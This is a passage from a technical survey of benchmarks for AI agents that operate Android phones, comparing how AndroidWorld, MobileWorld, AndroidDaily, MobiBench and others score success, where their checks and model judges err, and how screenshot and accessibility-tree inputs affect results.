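Some direct evidence suggests that this approach works. Im and colleagues ran M3A with GPT-4.1 on 105 AndroidWorld tasks and had three people judge the full records of its runs. AndroidWorld's checks matched the human verdicts 94.90% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 93.01% of the time. The overall success rate was 30.6% by the checks and 32.3% by the judges. On medium-length tasks, however, the checks passed more runs than the judges did (34.8% against 31.5%), so the checks can be too lenient as well as too strict.

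*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) provides indirect support from an audit of five other benchmarks. Of the "fail" verdicts it examined, 15.3% were wrong, either because the check rejected acceptable work or because the task was broken. In WorkArena, whose checks query a business application's records, none of the 24 verdicts was wrong, though one was unclear. In WebArena, which matches answers, the check rejected acceptable work in 21.7% of cases. The WorkArena sample is small, but the contrast suggests that AndroidWorld's question tasks, which also compare answers, may be more prone to scoring errors than its database checks.

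### Where the checks go wrong

A check on the phone's state is only as good as its author's idea of the correct state. Zhang found five templates whose official checks reject valid results:

- An agent has to copy reimbursable expenses from a text file. The file adds the word "Reimbursable" to each note, but the check requires the note without it, so an agent that copies the text faithfully fails.
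- An agent has to merge three notes into a new one. Markor adds ".md" to the new file's name by default, but the check requires a name with no extension.
- An agent has to record audio under a name that already ends in ".m4a". The check adds ".m4a" again and looks for a file with a double extension.
- In two templates, an agent has to set the brightness to maximum. The check accepts only the internal value 255, but Settings displays 100% for anything from 249 to 255. An agent that sees 100% has no reason to continue.

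Zhang's corrected checks changed 0 to 12 of each agent's 348 outcomes, raising its success rate by at most 3.4 percentage points. This is small compared with the effect of the step limit on Zhang's own agent, but large enough to reorder agents with similar scores. The corrections could only turn failures into successes, so they don't measure how often AndroidWorld passes work it should reject.

An agent can wrongly pass a task because the checks mainly cover the end result. Some tasks, for example, only require the agent to confirm that a setting such as Wi-Fi is already on, so the final state is correct even if the agent declares success without looking. A check may also miss side effects, such as an unwanted text message sent during a calendar task. The noise items help catch unwanted deletions, but only if the check confirms that they are still there. Otherwise an agent that emptied the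 calendar would pass a task to delete one event.

Checks that read the screen can also go wrong when the accessibility tree is out of date. Three AndroidWorld tasks take place on a web page in Chrome, where the agent has to draw, solve a maze or multiply numbers. Midscene, which develops software for automating interfaces, reports that the check looks for the text "Success!" in the accessibility tree after such a task. Midscene's engineers added retries because the tree sometimes still described the earlier page. They also thickened the brush in the drawing task so that the chosen colours would register more reliably. These changes may be sensible, but they mean Midscene ran a slightly different benchmark from the original.

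Writing and maintaining these checks takes a lot of work. Im and colleagues counted 17,458 lines of code in 92 files, or about 150 lines per task, and the people who write it must know how each app stores its data. If an update changes the storage format, someone has to notice that the check has stopped working, fix it and test it again. This work helps explain why AndroidWorld has only 20 apps and keeps their versions fixed. It also favours open-source apps, because anyone can examine how they work.

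### The human baseline

The AndroidWorld paper reports a human success rate of 80.0%. Rawles and colleagues asked two software engineers to carry out the tasks on an Android emulator, with one attempt at each. The engineers interpreted the task descriptions themselves. Most of their errors were misunderstandings or small mistakes, such as entering the wrong file extension. In other cases, they couldn't work out an unfamiliar interface on the first try.

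The baseline therefore measures how two technically skilled people do on their first attempt, often in apps that are new to them. Someone who used these apps every day would presumably do better. The sample is also too small and unrepresentative to give a good estimate for the general public. Some of the failures may have been caused by the benchmark itself. A wrong file extension is a human error if the request specified another one, but Zhang found that AndroidWorld's checks sometimes mishandle extensions.

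A separate group of six volunteers with programming experience worked through the tasks during development. They rated each task's difficulty, estimated how many steps it needed and looked for bugs. They found more than 30, which Rawles and colleagues fixed before release.

Agents have since passed the human score, and *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* reports a score of 100%. The comparison favours the agents because their developers can study failures on the same templates and try again, while the engineers had a single attempt. A score above 80% is therefore weak evidence that an agent operates a phone better than a practised user does.

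### MobileMiniWoB++

AndroidWorld can also run 92 small web tasks, called MobileMiniWoB++. They come from MiniWoB++, an older benchmark of simple artificial web pages on which an agent might have to enter a date and press a button. Rawles and colleagues put the pages inside an Android app and connected it to the code that runs the other tasks. JavaScript code in each page sets up the task and detects success, so AndroidWorld doesn't need to search a database for the result.

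The agent receives the same inputs (a screenshot and the accessibility tree) and has the same actions as in the main benchmark. It does not receive the DOM, which agents could use in the original. Some parts of the pages also look different on a phone. For instance, a date field opens Android's own date picker. To highlight text, the agent has to press and hold, then move the ends of the selection.

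Rawles and colleagues completed every task by hand to check that it was possible. They left out about a dozen that didn't suit a phone or an emulator. One required the user to chase a moving circle almost in real time. In others, trying to drag a shape scrolled the whole page and moved the task out of view. People scored 100% on MobileMiniWoB++, compared with 80.0% on the main benchmark. The AndroidWorld paper reports agents' results on 62 of the 92 tasks, a subset that earlier studies had used.

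According to Rawles and colleagues, the accessibility trees for these pages are often less complete than those of native Android apps. A likely reason is that a web page's tree depends on how the page's author built it. A coloured shape used as a target in an exercise may have no text or role, like the hand-drawn calendar described earlier. The tree should be more informative when an exercise opens a native date picker.

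Rawles and colleagues did not measure how much was missing from the trees. They suggested that incomplete trees were why marked screenshots helped M3A with GPT-4 Turbo on the web tasks but not in ordinary apps. This is plausible, but M3A's marks come from the same tree, so the agent could see an element that the tree lacks without being able to select it. Incomplete trees alone also cannot explain why adding marked screenshots lowered M3A's score on the same web tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

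## Live benchmarks built since AndroidWorld

By late 2025, the best agents on AndroidWorld's leaderboard completed more than 90% of its tasks, so the benchmark could no longer show much difference between strong agents. Its tasks are also narrow. *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that only 9.5% of them involve more than one app, and the agent never needs to ask the user for more information.

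Four newer live benchmarks are meant to correct this. MobileWorld, from Alibaba, has longer tasks, a simulated user who answers questions, and external tools. *VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on what people want from an assistant, not on what each app can do. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in commercial apps on real phones. AppSim-Bench replaces commercial apps with simulated copies, and Feng and colleagues tested it with an adapted M3A.

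| Benchmark | Tasks and apps | How it decides success | Input in the published tests | Best score at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileWorld, December 2025 | 201 tasks, 20 apps | State checks and answer matching | Screenshots | 51.7% (GPT-5 with a grounding model) |
| VenusBench-Mobile, April 2026 | 149 tasks and 80 variants, 27 open-source apps | State checks, with a model judge for some tasks | Screenshots only | 36.9% (Gemini 3 Pro with a grounding model) |
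| AndroidDaily, May 2026 | 350 tasks, 94 commercial apps | Model judge | Screen images, in each model's own format | 62.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| AppSim-Bench, September 2026 | 557 tasks, 17 simulated apps | State checks and answer matching | Marked screenshots with an element list, or plain screenshots | 50.27% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

Older comparisons list AndroidDaily with 235 tasks in 48 apps, which describes an earlier version from the *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025). That version also had a recorded part with 3,146 single actions.

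### Requests that are incomplete or wrong

In 45 of MobileWorld's tasks, the agent has to ask the user for missing information. The annotators wrote a complete request for each task, then removed a detail the agent needs. For example, in a request to email "Hello" to a particular address, they replaced the address with the name Kevin and made sure that the phone held no address for him. The agent has an extra action, `ask_user`, which sends a question to a second language model playing the user (GPT-4.1 in the published tests). This model's prompt contains the missing detail and instructions to decline unrelated questions.

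An agent that guesses missing details usually fails. For example, one request was for the driving distance to Tianjin "from my hometown", and the agent entered Shanghai without asking where the user's hometown was.

GPT-5 completed 62.2% of these tasks and Gemini 3 Pro 24.4%. Gemini probably failed many of them because it didn't ask questions. It asked an average of 0.36 per task, compared with 1.11 for GPT-5. On the tasks that needed neither questions nor tools, Gemini did slightly better than GPT-5 (55.6% against 54.0%).

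Kong and colleagues also score how efficiently an agent asks:

```
quality = sum of (success / number of questions) over the interaction tasks
          ÷ (interaction tasks + other tasks in which the agent asked)
```

A task earns 1 if the agent succeeds after asking one question and 0.5 if it succeeds after asking two. It earns nothing if the agent fails or never asks. GPT-5 had the highest score, 0.40. The formula discourages unnecessary questions, but it also penalizes an agent that sensibly checks before doing something irreversible.

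Another 40 tasks combine the phone with external tools, which the agent calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and other software. For example, the agent may use a tool to fetch a project's description from GitHub and then send a summary in a chat app. The tools can also cause problems. In one run, a tool returned a whole 20,000-token document when the agent needed a few figures from it, and the agent extracted the wrong ones.

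Some agents in the original MobileWorld tests had no action for asking questions or calling tools. GUI-Owl-7B completed 7.7% of the ordinary tasks but scored 4.5% overall, which is consistent with counting every unsupported task as a failure. In the *MAI-UI Technical Report*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a screenshot-only model to use both actions. It scored 41.7% on MobileWorld, about twice the 20.9% of the best single model in the original tests, and 76.7% on AndroidWorld.

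VenusBench-Mobile includes requests that conflict with what is on the phone. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete "all 3 notes" in a folder that holds four, and the agent should ask what the user meant. Gemini 3 Pro handled one of the 22 conflict tasks correctly, and GPT-5.1 handled none. The best result, three out of 22, came from the 8-billion-parameter version of MAI-UI. That model is much weaker overall (12.8%), so its training in asking questions may have helped, but a difference of two tasks is too small to confirm this.

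In other VenusBench-Mobile tasks, the user asks how to use an app or changes the request halfway through, or a phone call or app crash interrupts the agent. Gemini 3 Pro completed 75.0% of the tasks with interruptions. It completed none of the ten tasks that required it to follow a changing screen, such as stopping an audio recording when the timer reached a given time.

To diagnose failures, Gong and colleagues rate how much each task demands of five abilities: perception, understanding, decision, action and memory. Each rating has four levels, and the benchmark reports success separately for the lower two and the upper two. Success fell most steeply on tasks with high memory demands, which they take as evidence that memory is the main bottleneck. But because the ratings describe tasks rather than errors, an agent that fails a high-memory task by missing a button still gets a lower memory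 score. Difficult tasks also tend to demand several abilities at once, so the scores can't isolate the effect of each.

### Commercial apps and substitutes for them

MobileWorld covers some of the app categories missing from AndroidWorld by using open-source counterparts of commercial services. Mattermost stands in for the workplace chat app Slack, Mastodon for X, and a modified open-source shop for online retailers. Kong and colleagues run the servers themselves, so they can reset each one before a task and inspect it afterwards. The tasks are also longer. An agent with GPT-5 needed an average of 27.8 steps, compared with 14.3 on AndroidWorld. Of MobileWorld's tasks, 62.2% involve more than one app.

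AndroidDaily uses actual commercial apps, chosen based on their download and active-user counts, including the video app Douyin, the video editor CapCut and the social network rednote. Agents work on real phones with researcher-owned accounts, and each run is limited to 60 steps or 40 minutes. A person watches in case the phone's screen turns off or the agent is about to do something irreversible.

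These conditions reveal failures that may not appear in a more static benchmark. In one run, the agent correctly located a cinema in a list, but while the model was still working, the app inserted an AI-generated answer that pushed the list down, and the agent tapped a different item. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 14.7 seconds per step and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 30.0 seconds, long enough for the screen to change.

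The drawback is that nobody can repeat the test exactly. Sui and colleagues fixed the app versions and prepared the accounts, but recommendations and other online content still change. They gave each agent one attempt per task and described the success rates as a snapshot. Comparing agents tested in the same period is therefore more reliable than comparing results from different months.

AppSim-Bench replaces live content with invented data that can be reset, which makes the test repeatable. Its 17 apps imitate services such as WeChat, Amazon, WhatsApp and Spotify. Developers specified the data, pages and navigation. A coding agent then wrote candidate versions, which people tested and corrected. The Uber Eats copy took 23 rounds of correction across ten pages, in 2 hours and 22 minutes. At that speed, building a simulated app is far less of an obstacle than it was when AndroidWorld's developers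 chose their apps.

Feng and colleagues tested how realistic the copies look by showing people matched screenshots of real and simulated apps. In 46.3% of 510 judgments, people could not decide which was real. When they did decide, they mistook the copy for the real app 19.0% of the time.

How the copies behave matters more for an agent's score. Pages that no task needs show the message "page under development", so an agent that opens one can tell it has gone the wrong way. In a real app, it could wander further. Feng and colleagues replayed 654 runs and found that 28 of them (4.28%) reached such a page and still succeeded. Even if all 28 succeeded only because of the message, it would have raised the average score in this sample by about four points.

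The simulated tasks are hard even though many are short. About half need five steps or fewer, and the best agent completed 59.22% of these. In one longer task, the agent has to add up the prices of the three most expensive items in an Amazon cart. No agent found the correct total of 3,118.98. Every total they gave was too low, which suggests that they stopped scrolling before seeing the whole cart.

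### Deciding whether the agent succeeded

MobileWorld mostly uses state checks like AndroidWorld's. Its code queries a server's database in 95 tasks and inspects storage on the phone in 74. In 22 tasks, it compares a written answer with the correct one. In the remaining 10, it reads a modified app's record of changes, such as items removed from a cart. State checks require access to the app's data, which commercial apps do not give.

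A simulated app makes state checks possible for services that are normally closed. The developers set the app's contents, such as the items in a cart, so they can compare the agent's answer with a known correct one. When the agent replies in ordinary sentences, a program first extracts the relevant values. Feng and colleagues checked 3,933 of these extractions by hand and found no errors. The result is exact, but it applies only to the simulated version of the app.

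AndroidDaily has neither kind of access, so a vision-language model judges the record of each run. For every task, people write guidelines in advance that list what the agent must do, how good its output must be and what it must not do, such as paying when the user only asked to preview an order. The judge, called GRADE, notes evidence from the screenshots that may later disappear, such as a price on an intermediate screen. It compares the evidence with the guidelines and passes or fails the run. VenusBench-Mobile uses a similar judge only for tasks that need visual or semantic judgment and checks the rest in code.

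GRADE's verdict matched the researchers' final human label in 768 of 879 runs, or 87.37%, so it was wrong in about one case in eight. These errors don't simply add noise to an agent's score. Suppose that a judge makes the wrong decision on one in eight successes and one in eight failures, and that an agent attempts 400 tasks:

| True successes | Successes the judge passes | Failures the judge passes | Measured success rate | True success rate |
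|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 70 | 40 | 27.5% | 20% |
| 200 | 175 | 25 | 50.0% | 50% |
| 320 | 280 | 10 | 72.5% | 80% |

A weak agent's score rises because the judge wrongly passes some of its many failures, while a strong agent's score falls because it has more successes for the judge to wrongly reject. The measured success rate is 12.5% plus three-quarters of the true rate, so a real difference of 20 points between two agents appears as 15 points. Running more tasks does not remove this distortion.

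GRADE's actual errors were close to this pattern. It passed 86 of 666 failed runs (12.9%) and rejected 25 of 213 successful ones (11.7%). The true success rate across these runs was 24.2%, but GRADE's verdicts give 31.2%. If the same error rates applied to Gemini 3 Flash, its score of 62.0% would correspond to a true rate of about 65%. But the error rates cannot be the same for every agent, because an agent that completed nothing would then score about 13%, and MAI-UI-8B scored 9.7%. Correcting the scores would require error counts for each agent, and the published counts combine all agents.

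The choice of judge model matters even more. With the same guidelines and procedure, GPT-4o wrongly passed 279 of the 666 failed runs, which would raise the measured success rate to 53.4%, more than twice the true figure. Gemini 3 Pro made the fewest errors of the five judge models that Sui and colleagues tried. The two highest-scoring agents also use Gemini models, and it's impossible to tell from the combined counts whether the judge was more lenient towards them.

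People also find some of these runs hard to judge. Sui and colleagues gave 100 visually ambiguous runs to five people without special training. Using the guidelines, these people agreed with the expert label 56% to 67% of the time, compared with 73% for GRADE. A model judge is therefore reasonable where code can't check the result, but its scores are less exact than they look. By comparison, AndroidWorld's own checks matched human verdicts in about 95% of runs in the audit described earlier.

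### Scores since release

Scores on MobileWorld have risen, though recent results often leave out the tool tasks. *MAPLE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses only the other 161 tasks. It lists GPT-5 with its grounding model at 56.2%, and the highest leaderboard score it reports is 66.5%, by MagicGUI-Agent with GPT-5.4 and Seed 1.8. The paper's own agent, also called MAPLE, keeps notes on how interfaces behave. With Gemini 3 Flash it scored 60.25%, compared with 53.42% for an adapted M3A using the same model. With the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash, MAPLE's additions lowered the score from 62.73% to 59.63%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the notes restrict a stronger model that would otherwise recover by exploring.

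The newest models have scored higher on a different benchmark, *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on six platforms with long tasks, final-state checks and many purpose-built apps for services such as banking and shopping. On the 48 Android tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% and GPT-6-Astra 77.1%, while people who had not seen the tasks before scored 72.6%. Claude's lead over people is only about four tasks, and GPT-6-Astra's about two. Still, these results suggest that the low scores in the first table may not show the limit of current agents. For example, the 36.9% on VenusBench-Mobile was scored by Gemini 3 Pro, a model from 2025.

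### The input each benchmark allows

VenusBench-Mobile builds on AndroidWorld's software, which can supply the accessibility tree, but its evaluation gives agents only screenshots. A tree-only agent such as T3A therefore cannot take part, and M3A would have to run without its element list and numbered marks. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 ran as planners, with UI-Venus-72B as the grounding model. The scores measure how well agents work without the tree, so they cannot show whether it would have helped. A leaderboard full of screenshot-only agents would reflect the benchmark's input rule as much as the merits of screenshots.

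OS-Omni can supply screenshots, the accessibility tree or both, but Shen and colleagues report only screenshot results. They chose screenshots because every platform has them, while accessibility data varies between platforms and apps and may be incomplete or missing. This choice makes sense for comparing Android with Windows or iOS, but the results don't show which input works best on Android alone.

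MobileWorld's original agents also worked from screenshots, with coordinates or a separate grounding model, but the environment does not require this. Wang and colleagues ran both MAPLE and M3A on it with marked screenshots and elements taken from Android's records. On AndroidDaily, each model used its own released format where one existed, and Sui and colleagues did not vary any model's input. They list complete interface trees among the internal data that closed apps withhold, although their judge uses whatever accessibility data is available.

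AppSim-Bench reports results for models with different inputs in one table. Claude, GPT and Gemini models ran in the adapted M3A, which provides marked screenshots and an element list, while Qwen and Doubao models were prompted to give screen coordinates. The four highest scores, all between 49% and 51%, came from models in M3A. The best model answering with coordinates, Doubao Seed 1.6, scored 39.14%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 17.24% in M3A. Since no model was tested in both setups, the table cannot separate the effect of the input from the ability of the model.

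One audit suggests that the extra information may matter less in numerical tasks. Feng and colleagues examined 1,287 steps from failed numerical tasks in the simulated shopping app JD, by three agents that had marked screenshots and an element list. They found only one step in which the agent misread a value. The other failures came from mistakes in using the numbers, such as comparing or adding them wrongly, which a better view of the screen would not have fixed. The audit covers a single app and agents that already had both inputs, so it does not show how often the same models would misread prices from a screenshot or the tree alone.

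## Recorded benchmarks, which score single steps on saved screens

A recorded benchmark needs no running phone. People carry out tasks while software saves every screen and action. The agent then receives the request and one saved screen at a time. It proposes an action for each screen, and a program compares that action with what the person did. The agent always gets the next recorded screen, whatever it proposed. This makes the test fast and exactly repeatable, and it can cover commercial apps whose data a live check could not read.

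### Two early collections

*Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google collection of 715,142 demonstrations in Android apps and on websites. The annotators operated emulators with a mouse and keyboard and were told to imagine that a friend had asked them to do the task. The recordings contain screenshots and the text and icons that software detected in them, but no accessibility trees.

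The matching rules are loose. A tap counts as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen from the recorded tap, or if both taps fall in the same detected element after the program enlarges that element's box. For scrolls, only the axis has to match, so scrolling up can count as correct when the recorded scroll was down. On the contact form described earlier, 14% of the screen's width is 151 pixels. A tap 120 pixels left of the centre of the Save button would count as correct, although on a real phone it would press the star.

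*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) introduced AndroidControl, which has 15,283 demonstrations in 833 apps. Twenty annotators recorded them on physical phones over a year, and each step includes a screenshot and an accessibility tree. The matching rules are stricter about position, since a tap must fall inside the target element's box. They also count some different actions as equivalent, such as Android's back action and a tap on an on-screen Back button.

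AndroidControl's annotators wrote an overall request for each task and a short instruction for each step, such as "set the hours to 6". Researchers can give the agent only the request (the high-level test) or add the step instructions (the low-level test). A score is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used, because the results can differ greatly. In tests by Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) for *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, a 72-billion-parameter UI-TARS model matched 95.05% of steps at the low level and 79.37% at the high level.

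Researchers still use this kind of test. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (October 2026) scores agents on AndroidControl with both tap rules, using the 14% radius to measure grounding and the element's box to decide whether a step succeeded.

### Step accuracy and whole-task accuracy

Step accuracy is the percentage of steps on which the agent's action matches, including its target or text. Whole-task accuracy is the percentage of recorded tasks in which every step matches. If each step has the same chance *p* of matching, independently of the others, a task with *n* steps has a chance of *p* to the power *n*. Over eight steps, small error rates add up quickly:

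| Step accuracy | Whole-task accuracy over eight steps |
|---:|---:|
| 80% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 43.0% |
| 95% | 66.3% |
| 99% | 92.3% |

Li and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate that an agent needs 99% step accuracy to complete 95% of five-step tasks. Their fine-tuned model matched 64% to 71% of steps in five- and six-step tasks. It got every step right in 21.3% of the five-step tasks and 7.6% of the six-step ones.

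Real errors are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. On MobiBench, whose tasks average 8.21 steps, the best configuration with GPT-4.1 chose correctly on 81.06% of steps. The formula predicts a task completion rate of about 18%, but the actual rate was 42.72%, probably because the errors were concentrated in certain tasks, leaving others free of mistakes.

Errors also matter more when they fall on steps that every task requires. GUI-Owl-7B chose correctly on 61.30% of MobiBench's steps but completed no tasks. Im and colleagues found that small specialized models failed disproportionately at opening the app and declaring the task finished, each needed once per task. With those two steps excluded, GUI-Owl-7B completed 36.22% of tasks. Qu and colleagues also leave app-opening steps out of their AndroidControl scores, so two papers can correctly report different scores for the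 same model.

### The single-path fault

Most tasks can be done in more than one way, but a recording usually contains only one. If the annotator pressed the phone's back button and the agent taps the app's own back arrow, the distance rule in Android in the Wild counts the agent's action as an error. Rawles and colleagues had people review a small sample of one agent's runs and found that the automatic whole-task scores were a lower bound on the agent's true success rate.

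The fault lowers some scores more than others, so a better agent can score the same as a worse one. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives the example of a single screen with a recorded action, a valid alternative and an invalid action. Suppose two agents each choose the recorded action half the time. The rest of the time, one chooses the valid alternative and the other chooses the invalid action. Both have a step accuracy of 50%, although the first agent is always right. Training a model to raise this score can also teach it to copy the demonstrator and discourage it from choosing the alternatives it would need after a mistake.

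Recordings contain plain errors too. *AndroidControl-Curated* (Leung, Xi and Zuo, 2025) describes a step in the art app Artsy where search results are already on the screen but the recorded action is a swipe left. In a cooking app, the recorded action is to type a recipe's name, so an agent that first taps the search bar fails. After corrections, Qwen3-VL-235B's score on the high-level test rose from 61.2% to 76.5%.

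That increase overstates the faults in AndroidControl itself. Of the 15.3 points, 10.5 came from accepting any tap inside the target's box, which Li and colleagues' original rule already did, and 4.8 came from correcting tasks. The model's accuracy in choosing the type of action also rose from 67.3% to 82.9% when the tap rule changed, which that change cannot explain. Leung and colleagues looked for errors only in tasks that three agents, including this one, had all failed, so they would have missed any faulty recordings that made an agent's score too high. They also give the flawed share of the benchmark as about 30% in one place and over 70% in another.

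### Several accepted actions per step

MobiBench keeps the recorded path but accepts several actions at each step. When booking a flight, for example, an agent might press "Search Flights", type a destination into the search bar or choose a shortcut called "Explore Trips". If its choice is on the accepted list, the step counts as correct. The test then moves to the next screen of one default path and updates the agent's history as if it had taken the default action. An agent fails the whole task if it takes even one action that isn't on the list.

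The dataset has 508 tasks in 66 apps, with 4,173 screens and 12,339 accepted actions, an average of 2.95 per step. Im and colleagues built it with 27 annotators who were not experts:

1. They took tasks and default paths from four existing collections, including AndroidWorld.
2. Two models, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed every action that might advance each task.
3. Annotators added valid actions that the models had missed and removed wrong ones.
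4. Three annotators checked each step independently, and a majority vote settled the final list.

Returning to one path keeps the annotation work manageable. Annotators had to visit 991 screens for the AndroidWorld tasks. Im and colleagues estimate that recording every valid path would have required visiting about 6,533 screens.

They also infer from the average of 2.95 valid actions that a single-path test has up to a 66% chance of penalizing a valid action. That figure assumes an agent picks among the valid actions at random. Agents and annotators probably both favour the most obvious one, so the actual rate should be lower.

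In *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks for older adults, annotators record several ways of doing each task, and software merges matching screens into a graph. The agent can follow any recorded route and succeeds if it reaches the end and declares the task finished. It can stay on a longer route, which MobiBench does not allow, but only if an annotator has recorded that route.

### Comparison with live runs and human judges

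The comparison described earlier between AndroidWorld's checks and human judges was part of a test of MobiBench. Im and colleagues scored M3A running on GPT-4.1 in four ways on the same 105 tasks, averaging three runs. A task's screens are "simple" here if they average at most 25 elements, and "complex" if they average more than 40.

| Scoring method | Simple screens (43 tasks) | Moderate (46) | Complex (16) | All tasks |
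|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AndroidWorld's live checks | 44.57% | 23.18% | 14.58% | 30.63% |
| Single-path matching | 20.93% | 6.5% | 29.16% | 16.18% |
| MobiBench | 41.86% | 21.73% | 47.91% | 33.97% |
| Human judges | 46.51% | 24.39% | 17.36% | 32.27% |

Single-path matching gave the agent about half the success rate that the judges gave it. MobiBench's rate was within two points of the judges' rate, so accepting several actions as correct removed most of the overall error.

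Im and colleagues describe this as 94.72% agreement with human evaluators, but the figure appears to compare only the totals. MobiBench's 33.97% is 5.3% higher than the evaluators' 32.27%, and subtracting 5.3 from 100 gives 94.7. The same calculation reproduces the figures for single-path matching (50.15%) and AndroidWorld's live checks (94.90%) to within 0.02 points. So the 94.90% probably doesn't measure how often AndroidWorld's checks and the evaluators reached the same verdict on a run. Two methods can produce equal totals while disagreeing about many individual tasks.

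MobiBench's total is close to the judges' partly because its errors cancel out. It scored the agent slightly too low on simple and moderate screens and far too high on complex ones, at 47.91% against the judges' 17.36%. Im and colleagues attribute the high score to the default paths, because annotators tend to record the shortest route. When an agent chooses a valid but longer route, the test puts it back on the short one at the next step, so it never reaches the harder screens its choice would have led to. The single-path test follows the same short paths without accepting alternatives, and its score on complex screens was also above the judges', which supports this explanation. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 16 complex tasks.

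MobiBench can also be too strict, because it cannot test recovery. A live agent that opens the wrong menu can go back and still finish within the step limit, but on MobiBench the wrong tap fails the task. This may be why MobiBench gave M3A a lower score than the judges did (19.54% against 24.52%) on tasks of 12 or more steps, which leave more room for mistakes and corrections. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same models consistently did better live than on recordings, and suggests error recovery as a likely reason. Saved screens also leave out unexpected events such as crashes and pop-ups.

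Recorded tests also differ from live use in the history they give the agent, which normally describes the demonstrator's correct actions rather than the agent's own decisions and reasoning. In *UI-S1* (2025), high-level AndroidControl scores accounted for 47% of the variation in models' AndroidWorld results (an R² of 0.470), while a recorded test that kept each model's own history accounted for 93.4%. Qu and colleagues also found a closer relationship with AndroidWorld when they kept the model's own output after correct steps, though they used only six models and do not consider the method a substitute for live testing. Keeping that output can also change which model scores higher. With ordinary scoring, Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched an average of 60.03% of steps across five recorded benchmarks and Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct matched 59.39%. With the models' own output in the history, Qwen2.5-VL-7B barely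 changed, at 60.08%, while Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct rose to 63.05%.

The single-path fault can also make differences between models look smaller. On all 508 MobiBench tasks, the best configurations of GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 42.72% and 32.68%, a gap of ten points. With single-path matching, they scored 27.36% and 23.03%, a gap of 4.3 points.

### What saved screens can show about input type

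Recorded tests have a clear advantage for comparing inputs because every version of an agent faces identical screens. In a live test, a tree-only agent and a screenshot-only agent may take different first actions and then face different problems. With recordings, researchers can give the same model the tree, the image or both for the same decision, as Im and colleagues did with MobiBench. Any difference in step accuracy then comes from the input and its answer format, not from the effects of earlier actions.

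The choice of recordings can still favour one input. Android in the Wild has no trees, so it cannot test a tree-only agent in the usual sense. Li and colleagues discarded AndroidControl steps where a tap matched no element in the tree, and Im and colleagues included only tasks with complete tree data at every step. Both filters make scoring more consistent but remove many of the cases where a screenshot should help most. The contact form's hand-drawn camera button, for instance, would not appear as a target. A tree-only agent is therefore likely to do better on these two filtered tests than in apps with incomplete trees.

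The rules for judging taps also affect scores. Accepting taps within a 14% radius gives a screenshot-only agent credit for near misses that would press the wrong button on a phone. An agent that selects from a list can lose credit when the recorded target is not on the list. In Android in the Wild, 33% of episodes in the standard test sample included a tap outside any detected element, which Rawles and colleagues' text-based agent could not reproduce.

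Recorded tests also cannot measure how an input affects the rest of a task. After a missed tap, a screenshot might help an agent see that nothing has changed, or a tree might show that a box is still unchecked, but the recording moves to the next screen or the task ends. These tests do not penalize an input that takes longer to process, even though a live screen may change while the model is working.

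## Controlled comparisons: the same agent with different inputs

Researchers can measure how much an input matters by keeping the agent and the base model the same and changing only what the model sees. Few phone tests do this, and most of those that do add screenshots to an agent that already has the accessibility tree. The screenshots usually raised the success rate by a few points, often too little to rule out chance. Im and colleagues also removed the tree, and general models given only a plain screenshot failed almost every task.

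### M3A with and without screenshots

Rawles and colleagues ran M3A both with marked screenshots and in its tree-only form. In *AgentProg*, Tian, Wen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. M3A's model picks elements by number in both versions, so these tests measure what the screenshots add to its reading of the screen, not whether it can find a position in an image.

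| Benchmark | Base model | Tree-only | Marked screenshots | Difference, in points | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AndroidWorld (116 tasks) | GPT-4 Turbo | 30.6% | 25.4% | −5.2 | 5.9 |
| AndroidWorld | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.4% | 22.8% | +3.4 | 5.4 |
| AndroidWorld | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 39.7% | +8.7 | 6.3 |
| MobileMiniWoB++ (62 tasks) | GPT-4 Turbo | 59.7% | 67.7% | +8.0 | 8.6 |
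| MobileMiniWoB++ | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.4% | 40.3% | −17.1 | 8.8 |
| AW-Extend (19 tasks) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.7% | 28.9% | +5.2 | 14.3 |

AW-Extend is a set of long tasks that Tian and colleagues built with AndroidWorld's software. Some tasks chain several jobs together, such as working through a to-do list that involves the calendar, contacts and expenses. Others repeat one job 10 or 20 times. The two scores correspond to 4.5 and 5.5 tasks out of 19, so the inputs differ by one task. The half tasks could come from partial credit or from averaging two runs.

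The last column estimates the sampling error, which arises because a benchmark is only a small sample of the things people might ask an agent to do. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, the calculation for M3A with GPT-4 Turbo is:

```
standard error of one success rate = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

tree-only:            √(0.306 × 0.694 / 116)  = 4.3 points
marked screenshots:   √(0.254 × 0.746 / 116)  = 4.0 points
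difference:           √(4.3² + 4.0²)          = 5.9 points
```

By the usual 95% standard, a difference must be about twice its standard error (11.5 points here) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. None of the six differences is that large, although Gemini 1.5 Pro's drop on the web tasks comes very close.

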